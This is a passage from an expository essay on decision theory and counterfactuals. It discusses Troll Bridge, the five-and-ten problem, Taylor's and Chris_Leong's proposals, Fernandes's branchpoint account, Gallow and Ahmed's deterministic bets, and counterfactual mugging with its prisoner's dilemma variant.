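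Demski thinks that an agent much like EDT could pass both Troll Bridge and the five-and-ten problem if it treated conditional probability as basic. If an agent is certain of the material conditional "if I cross, I get −10" and gives crossing any positive probability, the ratio formula requires it to give −10 probability 1 conditional on crossing. If conditional probability is basic and crossing has probability zero, this doesn't follow. The agent could have the proof and still expect 10 from crossing, so the proof would no longer show that it had crossed for a bad reason. If Demski is right, giving every act a small chance makes Troll Bridge harder, because an agent with the proof must then expect −10 from crossing.

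### Taylor's two alternatives

The researcher Jessica Taylor prefers to avoid logically impossible worlds. She imagines a robot that learns that its source code is "A" and then does X. It later runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. Yet when it acted, it felt able to do Y. If there is a possible world where it does Y, then either A returns something other than X on those observations, which is a contradiction, or the robot has misdescribed that world.

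One of her two alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot does not know what A will return, so both acts are possible as far as it knows, and it can compare them using material conditionals. Once it knows that A returns X, every material conditional about what follows if A returns Y is true, so none is informative.

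Taylor thinks this makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well. An observer with more computing power may have settled questions that are still undecided for the robot, so the two will judge different conditionals to be informative. Spurious proofs are also a danger.

Demski doesn't think nonrealists should use material conditionals. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of receiving a prize and, if it receives the prize, a 0.01 chance of dancing. It considers the plan "if I receive the prize, I dance". Conditioning on that material conditional removes the worlds with a prize and no dance, which have a probability of 0.495. This leaves 0.005 for a prize and a dance and 0.5 for no prize. The probability of a prize therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, as if planning to dance made the prize less likely.

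Taylor replied that the agent should first learn that it has the prize and only then consider dancing. Demski agreed that this removes the difficulty except for agents that choose policies before observing anything. He still prefers to condition on the act itself, treating conditional probability as basic, and thinks this is truer to nonrealism.

Taylor preferred her other proposal, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had done Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would not have been A. The robot would have seen something else, perhaps "B", so there is no need for a world where A returns the wrong answer. This also blocks the spurious proofs. A robot that did Y would have had different code, so a proof that A returns X implies nothing about what would follow from doing Y.

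A drawback is that what the robot sees now depends on its whole policy, including what it will do later. Taylor accepts that the differences extend into the past. If the code had been B, the programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so.

Demski suspected that this only moves the contradictions further back, so that they arise between the code and the process that produced it. Taylor answered that if you go back far enough, you reach something that can differ without contradiction, such as the initial conditions or a random event.

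His more serious objection was that such worlds might be very different from the agent's own. Suppose an agent has played the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always paid 10 and going right 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine that its code makes it go right after all this experience. Agents with such code may mostly live in odd worlds, and in some of those going right may pay 100. The agent would then go right to be like the agents who get 100, but it would get 5.

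Taylor responded that an approach with logically impossible worlds does no better. It requires imagining that a program built to find the best option calculates that going right is best, which she considered the strangest hypothesis of all. She thought it easier to imagine that the agent is not a perfect maximiser, or wants something else. Demski found her proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the way he described. His objection seems stronger, because an agent that wants the larger payment needs to know what going right pays in its own world, no matter how natural it is to imagine another.

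In the same discussion, Taylor said she expected her proposal to have a lot in common with EDT and was not sure she had the right concepts for separating the two. She agreed with one reader that nothing determines which code the robot would have had instead of A. Another reader suggested using a copy of A that differs only in returning Y on this occasion. Taylor accepted this as one way of filling in the proposal, but she had also warned that inserting special cases into a program can be a stupid way to change it, and that a troll could punish an agent for it. She did not regard the theory as well worked out, but she preferred it because she thought logical counterfactuals could never be worked out at all.

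Taylor's proposal is also only a partial denial of counterfactual facts, since she said she wanted to be a nonrealist about logical counterfactuals and a realist about some others.

### Forgetting before choosing

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, suggests that an agent who knows too much should set some of its knowledge aside. His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor puts the million in the larger box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million there, will take that box alone. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take only that box, because no other act is consistent with what it sees, so strictly speaking it has nothing to decide.

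The agent can still compare its options if it erases what it knows about its own choice. It must also erase the fact that the box is full, because that reveals the choice. This leaves two consistent cases. An agent that takes one box sees the million and gets it, while an agent that takes both sees an empty box and gets $1,000, so taking one box is better. What the predictor does in the second case still depends on how that agent would respond to a full box, which it could never see. Chris_Leong has the predictor simulate the agent's response to a description of that impossible situation.

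The same method solves the five-and-ten problem. If the program remembers that it always maximises its payoff, it can only take the ten, and it has no decision to make. So it forgets this and remembers only that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. It doesn't have to prove anything about its own code or occasionally take the five to see what happens. On this account, chicken rules are tricks that let a program act as if it had forgotten that it always maximises.

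An agent can erase too much of what it knows about itself. Suppose that after taking one box, it will be offered a choice of $1,000 or $2,000, and after taking both, a choice of nothing or $10 million. If it has forgotten that it prefers more money, it can't predict its later choice, so it can't calculate the value of either present act. It can avoid this problem by comparing complete plans that cover both the present choice and the later one. The best plan with one box yields $1,002,000, and the best plan with both yields $10,001,000, so here it should take both boxes.

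Levi also thought that an agent must give up a prediction about its own act before it can choose. The erasure account extends this to any other knowledge from which the agent could infer the prediction. The worlds that the agent then compares are all consistent, and the account does not need Taylor's supposition about how different code came to be written.

Someone still has to decide what knowledge to erase. Chris_Leong describes his account as informal, and says that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem. Often several erasures would work. If Jack forgets that he is going to take the bus but still knows his bank balance and his health, the limousine costs him £1,998 more. If he forgets his bank balance as well, he will again think that a man who hires a limousine is probably rich. Both sets of alternatives are consistent, so he needs another criterion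 to choose between them.

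## Are counterfactuals in the map or in the territory?

Jack might say he should keep whatever knowledge gives the *right* answer about what would happen if he hired the limousine. But he isn't going to hire it, so it is unclear what could make an answer right. People on the forums where much of this debate takes place discuss the problem in terms of a territory, which is the world, and a map, which is somebody's model of it.

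The distinction seems to create a dilemma for the device view. If counterfactuals are only in the map, nothing in the world makes "Jack would lose £2,000" a better claim than "Jack would win £1 million", so a decision theory that relies on counterfactuals could recommend anything. If they are in the territory, there are facts about what would have happened, and the device view is false.

### Three meanings of "in the map"

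Someone who says that counterfactuals are in the map may mean any of these:

- Minds make counterfactuals, and there would be none if nobody asked what would have happened.
- Counterfactuals answer to no facts, so none of them is better than another.
- Counterfactuals are not about other worlds that exist.

The dilemma depends on the claim that no facts make counterfactuals true or false. That doesn't follow from counterfactuals being made by minds. Geographers invented lines of latitude, but a navigator who puts Lisbon at 50 degrees north is still mistaken. Nor does it follow from there being no other worlds. People who reject modal realism think there are none, yet many of them firmly believe that there are facts about what would have happened.

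The other half of the dilemma also needs more argument. On the device view, counterfactuals require no facts beyond what exists and happens in the actual world. Its defenders can therefore accept that the limousine firm's price list makes one answer about Jack better than another. The view faces a problem only if good advice depends on more than these ordinary facts.

### One resistor and two supplies

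The forum post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* discusses an example in which ordinary facts go a long way. In a version with different numbers, a 10-ohm resistor carries a current of 0.5 amperes at 5 volts. This fits Ohm's law, by which the voltage equals the current times the resistance. What would happen if the resistance were 20 ohms? Ohm's law doesn't say, because it allows the current to halve and also allows the voltage to double. The answer depends on the power supply:

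| | Supply that keeps the voltage steady | Supply that keeps the current steady |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ohms (actual) | 5 volts, 0.5 amperes | 5 volts, 0.5 amperes |
| 20 ohms | 5 volts, 0.25 amperes | 10 volts, 0.5 amperes |

An engineer would say that the voltage causes the current in one circuit and that the current causes the voltage in the other. Every meter reads the same in both circuits until somebody changes something. The difference is in how the two power supplies work, which one could discover by opening them.

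The post at first places these counterfactuals in the territory, because we can swap the resistor and see what happens. A commenter objected that unless somebody does swap the resistor, "we can swap it and see" is another claim about what would happen. The post's author agreed and concluded that counterfactuals are in the map, but added that a map must match the territory to be useful, which limits our choice of counterfactuals much as it limits our choice of probabilities.

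Another commenter described a method that needs no causal arrows. Circuit-analysis software takes a description of the components and their connections and solves equations for all the voltages and currents together. To answer the question about 20 ohms, one changes a number in the description and solves the equations again. We describe the supply by examining the actual one, and we trust the equations because they have worked for actual circuits. We need not suppose that any circuit anywhere fits the altered description. On the device view, much the same is true of the other worlds in decision theory.

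We still have to decide what to leave unchanged. If we fit the new resistor and also turn up the voltage supply until the current is back at 0.5 amperes, the voltage doubles in that circuit too. One person in the discussion suggested that turning a knob seems more basic than turning it until the current is right only because of our map. The author was not convinced, because getting the right current takes either a great coincidence or a control system that contains some model of the circuit. An animal might knock the knob of a circuit left in the woods, but it would be unlikely to then correct the current. The author called this argument very speculative, but if it is right, something in the territory favours leaving the supply alone.

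Our interests decide which questions we ask. A circuit's resistances and type of power supply are enough to answer every question about its voltages and currents, but none about how much its components weigh. Similarly, a coroner may find that arsenic caused Mr Smith's death while a judge finds that Mrs Smith caused it. They pick out different causes because they have different jobs, and both can be right, but a coroner who blamed the soup spoon would be wrong.

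A thermostat is a harder case from the same discussion. Turning it up warms the room, but the physical process is a loop in which the device measures the temperature, adjusts the burner and measures again. The post's author thinks that "the dial controls the temperature" is a correct model at its own level, while "the warmth a few minutes later made me turn the dial" is not. The author admits that nobody yet understands very well what makes such a model correct. The same question applies to electrical current supplies, which engineers usually build from a voltage supply and a feedback controller.

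### Events that nobody can repeat

The question about the resistor is easy partly because we can try it tomorrow. Suppose instead that the circuit burned up last night, and someone asks what would have happened if we had swapped the resistor at noon yesterday. We can't go back and check, but we can answer from what we know about components of that kind.

One commenter on the post proposed giving up counterfactuals altogether. The commenter argued that we should never ask what a system would have done, only what it *will* do in a similar set-up if we do X, because we can't change the past and advice concerns the future. We lose very little by this in the resistor case.

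One objection is that science would lose a great deal without hypothetical reasoning, which does seem indispensable. Chris_Leong asks us to imagine doing physics without being able to say "imagine a frictionless ball", or mathematics without being able to suppose something that may turn out false. The physicist does need her hypothesis, but she doesn't need a fact about what a frictionless ball would do over and above the behaviour of real ones. No set-up with a frictionless ball will ever exist, so her question can't be about one. She can test the model on balls with less and less friction, and she will drop it if it predicts their behaviour badly.

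A coin toss is a harder case. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Many people would say, "If you had bet, you would have won." Facts about similar tosses do not support this, since coins like yours land heads only half the time. The judgement depends on holding the result of this particular toss fixed while changing the bet. If there is a further fact about how the coin would have landed had you bet, it would matter here.

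### What counterfactuals are for

Philosophers usually defend a method for evaluating counterfactuals by showing that it agrees with our intuitions. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects that this doesn't explain why we should care about the results, and that a method may fit our intuitions only because somebody designed it to. She instead starts from a purpose that counterfactuals serve and works out which method suits it.

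The job she has in mind is helping us reason from evidence. Say your friend Clare met you at a café this morning, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't turned up. You would probably have got a text explaining why. To reach this answer, you imagine some earlier mishap that kept her away, rather than imagining her walking up to the café and inexplicably swerving past it.

Her method follows this reasoning in three steps:

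1. Rewind to the latest time when it was as unsettled as it ever was whether Clare would come. (Ideally the chance was about 0.5, but less will do if it never got that high.)
2. Keep the history of the world up to that time. If the laws are deterministic, keep only the large-scale history and leave open exactly what each molecule was doing.
3. Find the chance of the result, given that history and given that Clare does not come.

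Suppose Clare had a 0.5 chance of not coming at that time, and if she didn't come, there was a 0.9 chance that she had slipped in the bath. Then "if she had not come, she would have slipped in the bath" has a probability of 0.9, and Fernandes would count it as roughly true. Slipping must have had a chance of at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the method doesn't explain her absence by something wildly unlikely. You can also apply what you learn about Clare to other cases. If Georg is about as reliable as she is and doesn't arrive for lunch, you can infer that he has probably had a mishap.

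These chances come from the laws of physics and a standard probability distribution over the possible arrangements of molecules, so they don't depend on what anyone knows about Clare. In this sense, Fernandes's counterfactuals depend on facts. She also denies that having a function makes something less real, since for any relation we believe in, we can ask why we reason about it. So the usefulness of counterfactuals does not establish the device view. Her account still fits that view fairly well, because it uses only chances and the actual history, and she grants that exactly what we keep from that history is an idealisation that suits our reasoning.

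For the coin, the latest unsettled moment is when you were deciding whether to bet. The coin had not yet landed, so "you would have won" has a probability of only 0.5. Some philosophers would keep the actual result, because your bet had no influence on it. Fernandes prefers not to, and suspects that we regret the missed bet because we are used to cases where earlier events settle the result and somebody could have known it in advance. Using 0.5 is a reasonable policy for future bets, but it is an awkward answer to someone who wants to know how this toss would have turned out, because on Fernandes's account there is nothing more to know.

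The account also separates counterfactuals from control. Suppose you are so good at swatting flies that you decide to swat whenever a fly appears and never otherwise. A fly has just appeared, so you decide to swat it. Your decision was last unsettled before the fly appeared, so the method implies that if you had not decided to swat, there would have been no fly. This is sound reasoning from evidence, but your decision does not control whether a fly appears.

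Fernandes concludes that no single account of counterfactuals can serve both as a source of evidence and as a guide to what you control. Earlier events have to vary in the first case, so that the world goes on behaving normally, but have to stay fixed in the second. She would test for control by asking whether your decision raises the probability of an outcome, given the evidence you have while deliberating, including your own beliefs and desires. You can already see the fly, so deciding not to swat leaves the probability that it is there at 1. This resembles the tickle defence of EDT in the smoking lesion case. If she is right, a causal decision theorist can't get the numbers for the formula just by finding out which counterfactuals are true, because some true ones are bad guides to action.

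### Do we need counterfactuals to explain counterfactuals?

Calling a method useful means that people who use it do better than they would with some other method, and Chris_Leong argues that this comparison already relies on counterfactuals. He asks why we don't construct crazy ones, such as "if I published this post, the world would explode". The natural answer is that someone who reasoned like that would do badly, but this compares how people would fare with different methods in various possible circumstances, which requires a prior view about which circumstances are possible. A person who thought the only possible worlds were ours and one with unicorns and fountains of gold would test every method on those two. According to Chris_Leong, such a person will normally approve the method they started with.

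He concludes that we can understand counterfactuals only from within a counterfactual perspective, and he offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on the idea. He does not think this circularity discredits counterfactuals. If we keep asking for justifications, we must eventually argue in a circle or stop without a reason, and he thinks the circle may be better. He compares his view to Immanuel Kant's view that the mind supplies some of the basic forms of our experience, such as space and time. Unlike Kant, he allows evidence to revise the starting point, as relativity revised our ideas of space and time.

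One commenter replied that a counterfactual is just a model's output for an unobserved input, so anyone who can make predictions can get counterfactuals with almost no extra work. Chris_Leong answered that a predictive model needs counterfactuals too. Another commenter denied this, arguing that prediction and counterfactual reasoning both use a procedure that is neutral between them. The circuit software, for example, solves the equations for 20 ohms in the same way whether somebody is about to fit the new resistor or the old one burned up last night. This seems to show that one can *calculate* counterfactuals without first having the concept. Chris_Leong accepts that somebody could manipulate the symbols like this, but doubts that they would understand what they were doing.

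Other commenters disputed the justification. One wrote that "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000" is also circular, and that nobody would pay. Another pointed out that people don't have to treat their list of possibilities as final, because they can learn from an expert that something they had ruled out is possible.

This circularity matters especially for the device view, since its defenders cannot appeal to further facts and have to say that their models are useful. But the circle isn't vicious, because it doesn't protect every method from criticism. Anyone who expects the world to explode when they publish a post, and then publishes it, will find out that they were wrong. A method can also fail by its own standard. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has made its guess, CDT favours acquiring a disposition to take one box, so an agent using CDT to choose a method for future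 problems of this sort would not choose CDT.

It also doesn't settle which method to use. Causal theorists would still judge a particular act by their own counterfactuals, and evidentialists by conditional probabilities.

### When the past determines every choice

When we changed the resistor, we left the supply and the laws of physics alone. Determinism makes it much harder to change a choice this way. If the laws are deterministic, the initial state of the universe allows only one later history. Suppose Jack takes the bus in that history. A world where he hires the limousine must then differ from ours in its laws or its initial state.

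In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow (2021) focuses on counterfactuals that hold fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. He sets aside those that *backtrack*, such as "If the man had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten the night before."

With that reading in mind, four claims about Jack all look true:

1. If he had hired the limousine, no law of nature would have been broken.
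2. If he had hired it, the universe would have begun in the same way.
3. If he had hired it, at least something would have been different.
4. If two things would each have been the case, then anything that follows from them together would also have been the case.

The claims can't all be true if the laws are deterministic. The laws and the beginning of the universe together imply everything that actually happens. So by claims 1, 2 and 4, everything would have been just as it is, even if Jack had hired the limousine, which contradicts claim 3.

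David Lewis gave up claim 1. On his account, a small "miracle", an event that breaks one of our laws, would have occurred shortly before Jack's choice. Cian Dorr gives up claim 2, so that the past would have been slightly different all the way back. Giving up claim 3 is worse, because then nothing depends on what anybody chooses. Some philosophers might welcome this and say that deliberation is pointless in a deterministic world, but Gallow answers that we would still want to explain things there. Scientists often explain things by describing how one thing depends on another, and their explanations can be good whether or not the scientists were free to give them.

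None of this looks worrying on the device view, because a model in which Jack hires the limousine can include a miracle or an altered past without either having occurred anywhere. Arif Ahmed has devised bets where it matters which of the two the model includes.

### Two bets that causal decision theory gets wrong

In Gallow's version of the first bet, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever breaks them. You must choose between two bets:

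| | Nothing ever breaks a law | Something breaks a law |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take A, since you are certain that the first column is the actual one. Now evaluate the bets with Lewis's counterfactuals. If you are in fact going to take A, you will get $10, but taking B would have required a miracle, so B would have paid $11. If you are in fact going to take B, you will get $1, and A would have required a miracle and paid nothing. Let q be your credence that you will take A, and let utility equal dollars. By the formula that uses the probabilities of counterfactuals:

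- U(A) = q × 10 + (1 − q) × 0 = 10q
- U(B) = q × 11 + (1 − q) × 1 = 10q + 1

So B comes out $1 better whatever q is, and under CDT you should take a bet you are certain will pay $1 over one you are certain will pay $10.

The second bet has the same payoffs, but the first column is now the case where the universe began in a particular state c, which you are certain it did. On Dorr's counterfactuals, if you had taken the bet you didn't take, the universe would have begun differently, so B again wins by $1. Lewis's counterfactuals give the right answer here, as Dorr's do in the first case. If we deny that anything would have been different, all acts have the same utility, so CDT never rules any of them out.

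EDT handles this case without trouble. As long as you give some credence to taking each bet, your credence in the laws and in c stays at 1 when you condition on taking either one, so A is worth $10 and B is worth $1. This suits people who want to use only ordinary credences about the actual world, and it spares them from having to say whether a law would have failed or the past would have been different.

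Causal theorists have several replies. James Joyce denies that these are genuine decisions. Dorr thinks the situations are too far-fetched for us to trust our judgements about them. He also points out that it matters how the bet describes the beginning of the universe. If it pays out when "the universe began in whatever state it actually began in", then A pays $10 in every possible world, and CDT recommends it. The problem arises only if the bet specifies c independently, for example by listing where all the particles were, and you are certain that the list is right. That is an odd position to be in. But CDT is meant to tell us what is rational given any beliefs, and a reader can see which bet pays more without being in that position.

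In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020), Sandgren and Williamson argue that deterministic cases do not undermine CDT's counterfactual model of deliberation. Gallow lists their later work among proposals to modify the theory.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

Gallow himself wants to change the counterfactuals. He accepts claims 1, 2 and 3 about Jack and gives up claim 4. In his view, we can't evaluate a causal counterfactual until we know what influences what. Jack's choice influences neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe, so if he had hired the limousine, the laws would still have held and the universe would have begun the same way. With these counterfactuals, A is worth $10 and B is worth $1 in both of Ahmed's cases, and CDT recommends A.

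This puts causal influence before counterfactuals. Someone could hold that influence is part of the territory and that we work out counterfactuals from it, like the readings for the 20-ohm resistor. They would then need an account of influence that doesn't use counterfactuals, such as the one Fernandes bases on the probabilities an agent could use in deliberation.

A bet on both propositions at once raises a further difficulty. Suppose that A pays $10 if nothing ever breaks a law *and* the universe began in state c, and nothing otherwise. B pays $1 or $11 as before. You are certain of both propositions, so you should take A again. But no possible world combines both with an act you don't actually perform. If the theory implies that at least one of them would have been false, B comes out $1 better, as it did for Lewis and Dorr. If it implies that both would have been true, it recommends A,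 but only by describing a situation that couldn't exist.

The second answer is easier to accept on the device view than on realism. An engineer may use a model that combines two convenient assumptions that can't both hold, as long as it gives good results. A realist has to say that an impossible situation is what would really have come about. On the device view, though, we still need to know when an impossible combination leads to good advice, since a decision table could equally well contain one in which Jack hires the limousine for nothing.

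Boris Kment, whom Gallow also mentions as having modified CDT in response to these cases, mixes causal and evidential ideas. According to Kment, we should evaluate an act by considering possible worlds where the agent does it and everything the decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. We should value the act by how probable a good outcome is in those worlds, not by how likely the act is to *cause* one. When we evaluate an act, we should also assume that it is compatible with all these unaffected facts.

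In Ahmed's cases, the laws and the beginning of the universe are among the unaffected facts. When you evaluate either act, you assume that it is compatible with them, so you expect A to pay $10 and B to pay $1, and you take A. The theory also handles the bet on both propositions, because you never consider an act together with a past that rules it out.

Kment wants this account to agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are another fact that the act doesn't affect. This requires some care if the laws are deterministic, because an act is then compatible with the whole past only if the past led to it. An agent who assumes that taking one box is compatible with the past is therefore assuming that they were always going to take one box, in which case a good predictor would have foreseen it and put in the million. A theory that recommends taking both boxes has to block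 that inference while still letting the same kind of assumption settle what the bets will pay.

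## Why act for the sake of an outcome known not to be actual?

In Ahmed's cases, you clearly shouldn't give up $9 for the sake of a possibility you are certain is false. Some decision theorists think that an agent in a similar position should give up $100. The forum writer Nesov (2009) introduced the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging*. A predictor called Omega, whose honesty the agent has no reason to doubt, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the $100.

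| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay after tails | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Agent would refuse after tails | nothing | nothing |

Before the toss, the two policies have these expected values:

- paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After tails, the agent knows that the first column is not the actual one. Paying now loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

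Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent has never heard of the game, so it has promised nothing, and it will never meet Omega again. If it had known in advance, it could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing even after tails. According to LessWrong's reference page on the puzzle, there is general agreement that an agent that can commit itself beforehand should do so. The dispute is over whether an agent that had no chance to commit should pay.

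### Why conditioning refuses and updateless choice pays

CDT and EDT both recommend that the agent keep its money here, because both condition on everything it has observed. Once it has seen tails, neither theory gives any weight to heads. Barnett explains this in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, using a version with a $5 payment and a $1,000,000 prize.

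An updateless agent keeps the heads column because it follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program that chooses its own output. The program starts with $100 and considers both results of the toss. If its output after tails is "pay", it ends with nothing after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If its output is "refuse", it has $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, as before.

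The calculation holds even if Omega is an imperfect predictor. Since the prize is a hundred times the price, choosing "pay" only has to make Omega more likely to predict "pay" by more than one percentage point.

An updateless agent still uses its evidence. In another of Dai's examples, a program has to give the probability that each ball drawn from an urn will be red, and more accurate probabilities score higher. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The best policy is to answer 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, just as conditioning would. Updateless choice and conditioning give different answers only when what the agent does after one observation affects what it gets after another.

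cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, says that the agent doesn't even notice which result it has seen, because the weights of the two results never change. One reader was confused by this, since the agent plainly does learn that the coin landed tails. cousin_it answered that two places depend on the agent's present state. One is the payment after tails, and the other is Omega's forecast after heads. The updateless agent chooses for both.

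This explains how the theory arrives at "pay", but an agent that has just seen tails may still wonder why it should act on that verdict.

### Does the money help somebody?

If Lewis is right about possible worlds, the agent has a real counterpart whose coin landed heads. The payment cannot benefit that counterpart, because, as with the swimmer and the drowning child, nothing the agent does here changes what happens in that world. An agent that pays may take its act as evidence that its counterpart is rich, but this is a reason to pay only if the agent cares how its counterpart is doing.

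The case for paying is stronger with a quantum coin, because on the Everett interpretation the heads branch is as real as this one. Before the toss, an agent that cares about its successors in proportion to their weights should want to be an agent that pays. After the coin lands tails, the person in the heads branch is more like a sibling than a successor. If the agent cares about that person even a fiftieth as much as about itself, it should still be willing to pay $100 for that person to receive $10,000. The device view can allow this reason, since it denies only that *merely possible* worlds are real, and these branches would be actual. Nesov rules this reason out by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches.

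There is another way for a real person to benefit. Omega might make its forecast by simulating the agent in such detail that the simulated agent can't tell it is simulated. An agent that Omega seems to be asking for $100 should then wonder whether it is the simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads. Suppose Omega runs the simulation once after heads and never after tails. The agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, and if the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich, paying is worth

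0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

by its *present* credences. So it should pay, but this agent doesn't know that the coin landed tails. The reason disappears if Omega can make its forecast without creating anyone who might be uncertain in this way.

### Keeping to a plan that nobody made

Someone may instead mean that the agent should carry out a plan it endorsed earlier. People often think they have reason to do what they resolved to do, even when doing so is no longer useful. This reason doesn't require other worlds, since a past resolution is an actual event.

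But Nesov's agent never resolved to pay. At most, it *would have* endorsed paying if someone had asked it before the toss, and this is itself a counterfactual. The device view can treat this counterfactual as a calculation from the agent's earlier opinions, but it is harder to see how the result could bind the agent as a promise does.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar case. A company sells a hundred lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. When only two are left, the seller comes to your house while you are out, and your friend Bob buys one for you. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, but it turns out to be the losing one. Most people would repay Bob. Another commenter points out that you have a friendship to protect and may want Bob to do the same again. Bob also spent $100 on your behalf. These reasons don't apply to Omega, which has spent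 nothing and will never come back.

Barnett, who defends paying, looks for support in a case of Derek Parfit's. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to rescue you if you promise a reward when you get home. You can't lie convincingly, so if you are going to refuse to pay once you are safe, the driver will see this and leave you. An agent that ignores some of its later observations can promise sincerely, so it gets home.

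Unlike Nesov's agent, the traveller actually received a benefit, the rescue. Paying afterwards brings no further benefit, but it completes a plan that saved the traveller's life. Someone can therefore think the traveller should pay the driver but Nesov's agent should refuse Omega. Barnett accepts that the case for paying Omega has to come from examples like the traveller's, and sees "no compelling argument" for it in the mugging itself.

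### The best score in a model

"Pay" might also just mean that paying has the higher score in a model where the coin is still open. This is true and consistent with the device view. The heads column describes a result that was possible given what the agent knew before the toss, and the sum comes to $4,950 even if nobody wins $10,000 in any world.

The report also gives some people a reason to act. Suppose someone writes a program and sends out a thousand copies, each to face its own toss. If the program pays, about half the copies will win $10,000 each and the rest will lose $100 each, so the owner gains about $4,950,000. If it refuses, the owner gains nothing. All of that money is actual. A person who expects to play many such games has the same reason to become someone who pays.

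An agent that faces a single toss and has seen tails can grant that paying scores better and still ask why it should care. Defenders of paying often reply that we do decision theory in advance, to guide our later choices. For readers of the puzzle, both results are possible, and paying does better on average. Chris_Leong also thinks the agent should pay, but he objects that this argument is circular, because the average includes the heads result and the agent is asking whether that result should count. He also points out that recommending a policy for future muggings is easy, and that the hard case is an agent already in one that hasn't thought about it before.

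An agent could care about what would have happened to it. This is close to Dai's view of probabilities as a measure of how much one cares about each world, and it gives the agent a reason to pay even after the coin lands tails. Such a preference is coherent, but few people who want money want it in a world they know isn't theirs.

The score also depends on which credences count as the earlier ones. One of Nesov's readers imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. Say the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Then the policies are worth:

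- paying Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950
- refusing Omega: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Someone replied that once Omega has appeared, the agent can be nearly certain it is dealing with Omega. That reply relies on something the agent has learned, and another reader asked why the agent may update on whom it has met but not on how the coin landed.

In practice we have no reason to expect Omega more than No-mega, and without the coin, a prior that treats them as equally likely favours refusing (worth $5,000) over paying (worth $2,475). A defender of paying can say that the puzzle is about an agent that knew Omega's rules but not yet the result of the toss. In Nesov's story, though, the agent learned both at once, so it never held the credences that are supposed to guide it.

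### Is "pay" a mistake?

The simplest response to the verdict is that it's wrong. The agent knows exactly what each act will bring, and one brings $100 less. Some philosophers hold, as a principle of rationality, that an agent in this position must take the larger payoff. The device view gives a straightforward reason to agree. On that view, a model is a guide to choosing under uncertainty, and once the agent has seen the coin, a column for heads no longer represents any uncertainty.

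Schwarz objects in similar terms to functional decision theory, a relative of updateless choice that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. He thinks it gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In his view, someone who sees $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other should take both.

Larger stakes make the mistake look worse. In a variant from one of Nesov's readers, Omega says that it would have revealed something of enormous value to the world had the coin landed heads, but that since it landed tails, it wants the agent to kill fifteen people. Another reader answered that they would kill them. Many people would refuse for reasons unrelated to the coin, so the case doesn't show that paying $100 is wrong. But it illustrates that an agent who pays gives up something real and gets nothing real in return.

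The refuser has to admit that agents like it do worse on average in such games. It explains this as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that Omega rewards people for being disposed to act irrationally.

### When refusing costs money on both results

Chris_Leong and cousin_it independently thought of a variant that is harder to dismiss, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates it. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 *whichever* way it landed. It then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result. With a perfect predictor, there are four policies:

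| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer than one that never does, however the coin lands. This gain is in the actual world, so the agent doesn't have to trade a loss there for a gain in another world. It gets the money because Omega actually made a forecast and paid out because of it, even though the forecast concerned a result that did not occur.

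The variant is called a prisoner's dilemma because the agent after heads and the agent after tails are each tempted to let the other pay. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have paid after tails, it gets $10,000 by refusing and $9,900 by paying. If it would have refused after tails, it gets nothing by refusing and loses $100 by paying. Refusing is $100 better either way, so a causal theorist who holds the forecast fixed will refuse.

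An evidentialist may not. Suppose the agent has seen heads, and has credence 0.99 that Omega predicts it would do after tails whatever it in fact does now. Then:

- paying: 0.99 × $10,000 − $100 = $9,800
- refusing: 0.01 × $10,000 = $100

So EDT recommends paying although the agent has conditioned on heads, and it does so whenever this credence is above 0.505.

Chris_Leong argues that the variant shows agents shouldn't consider only the result they have seen, and so should pay in the original puzzle too. One critic answered that an agent can consistently pay in the variant and refuse in the original, because paying goes with an actual gain only in the variant. The critic seems right, since the evidentialist's calculation includes no money from the result that didn't happen, while every calculation that favours paying in the original puzzle does.

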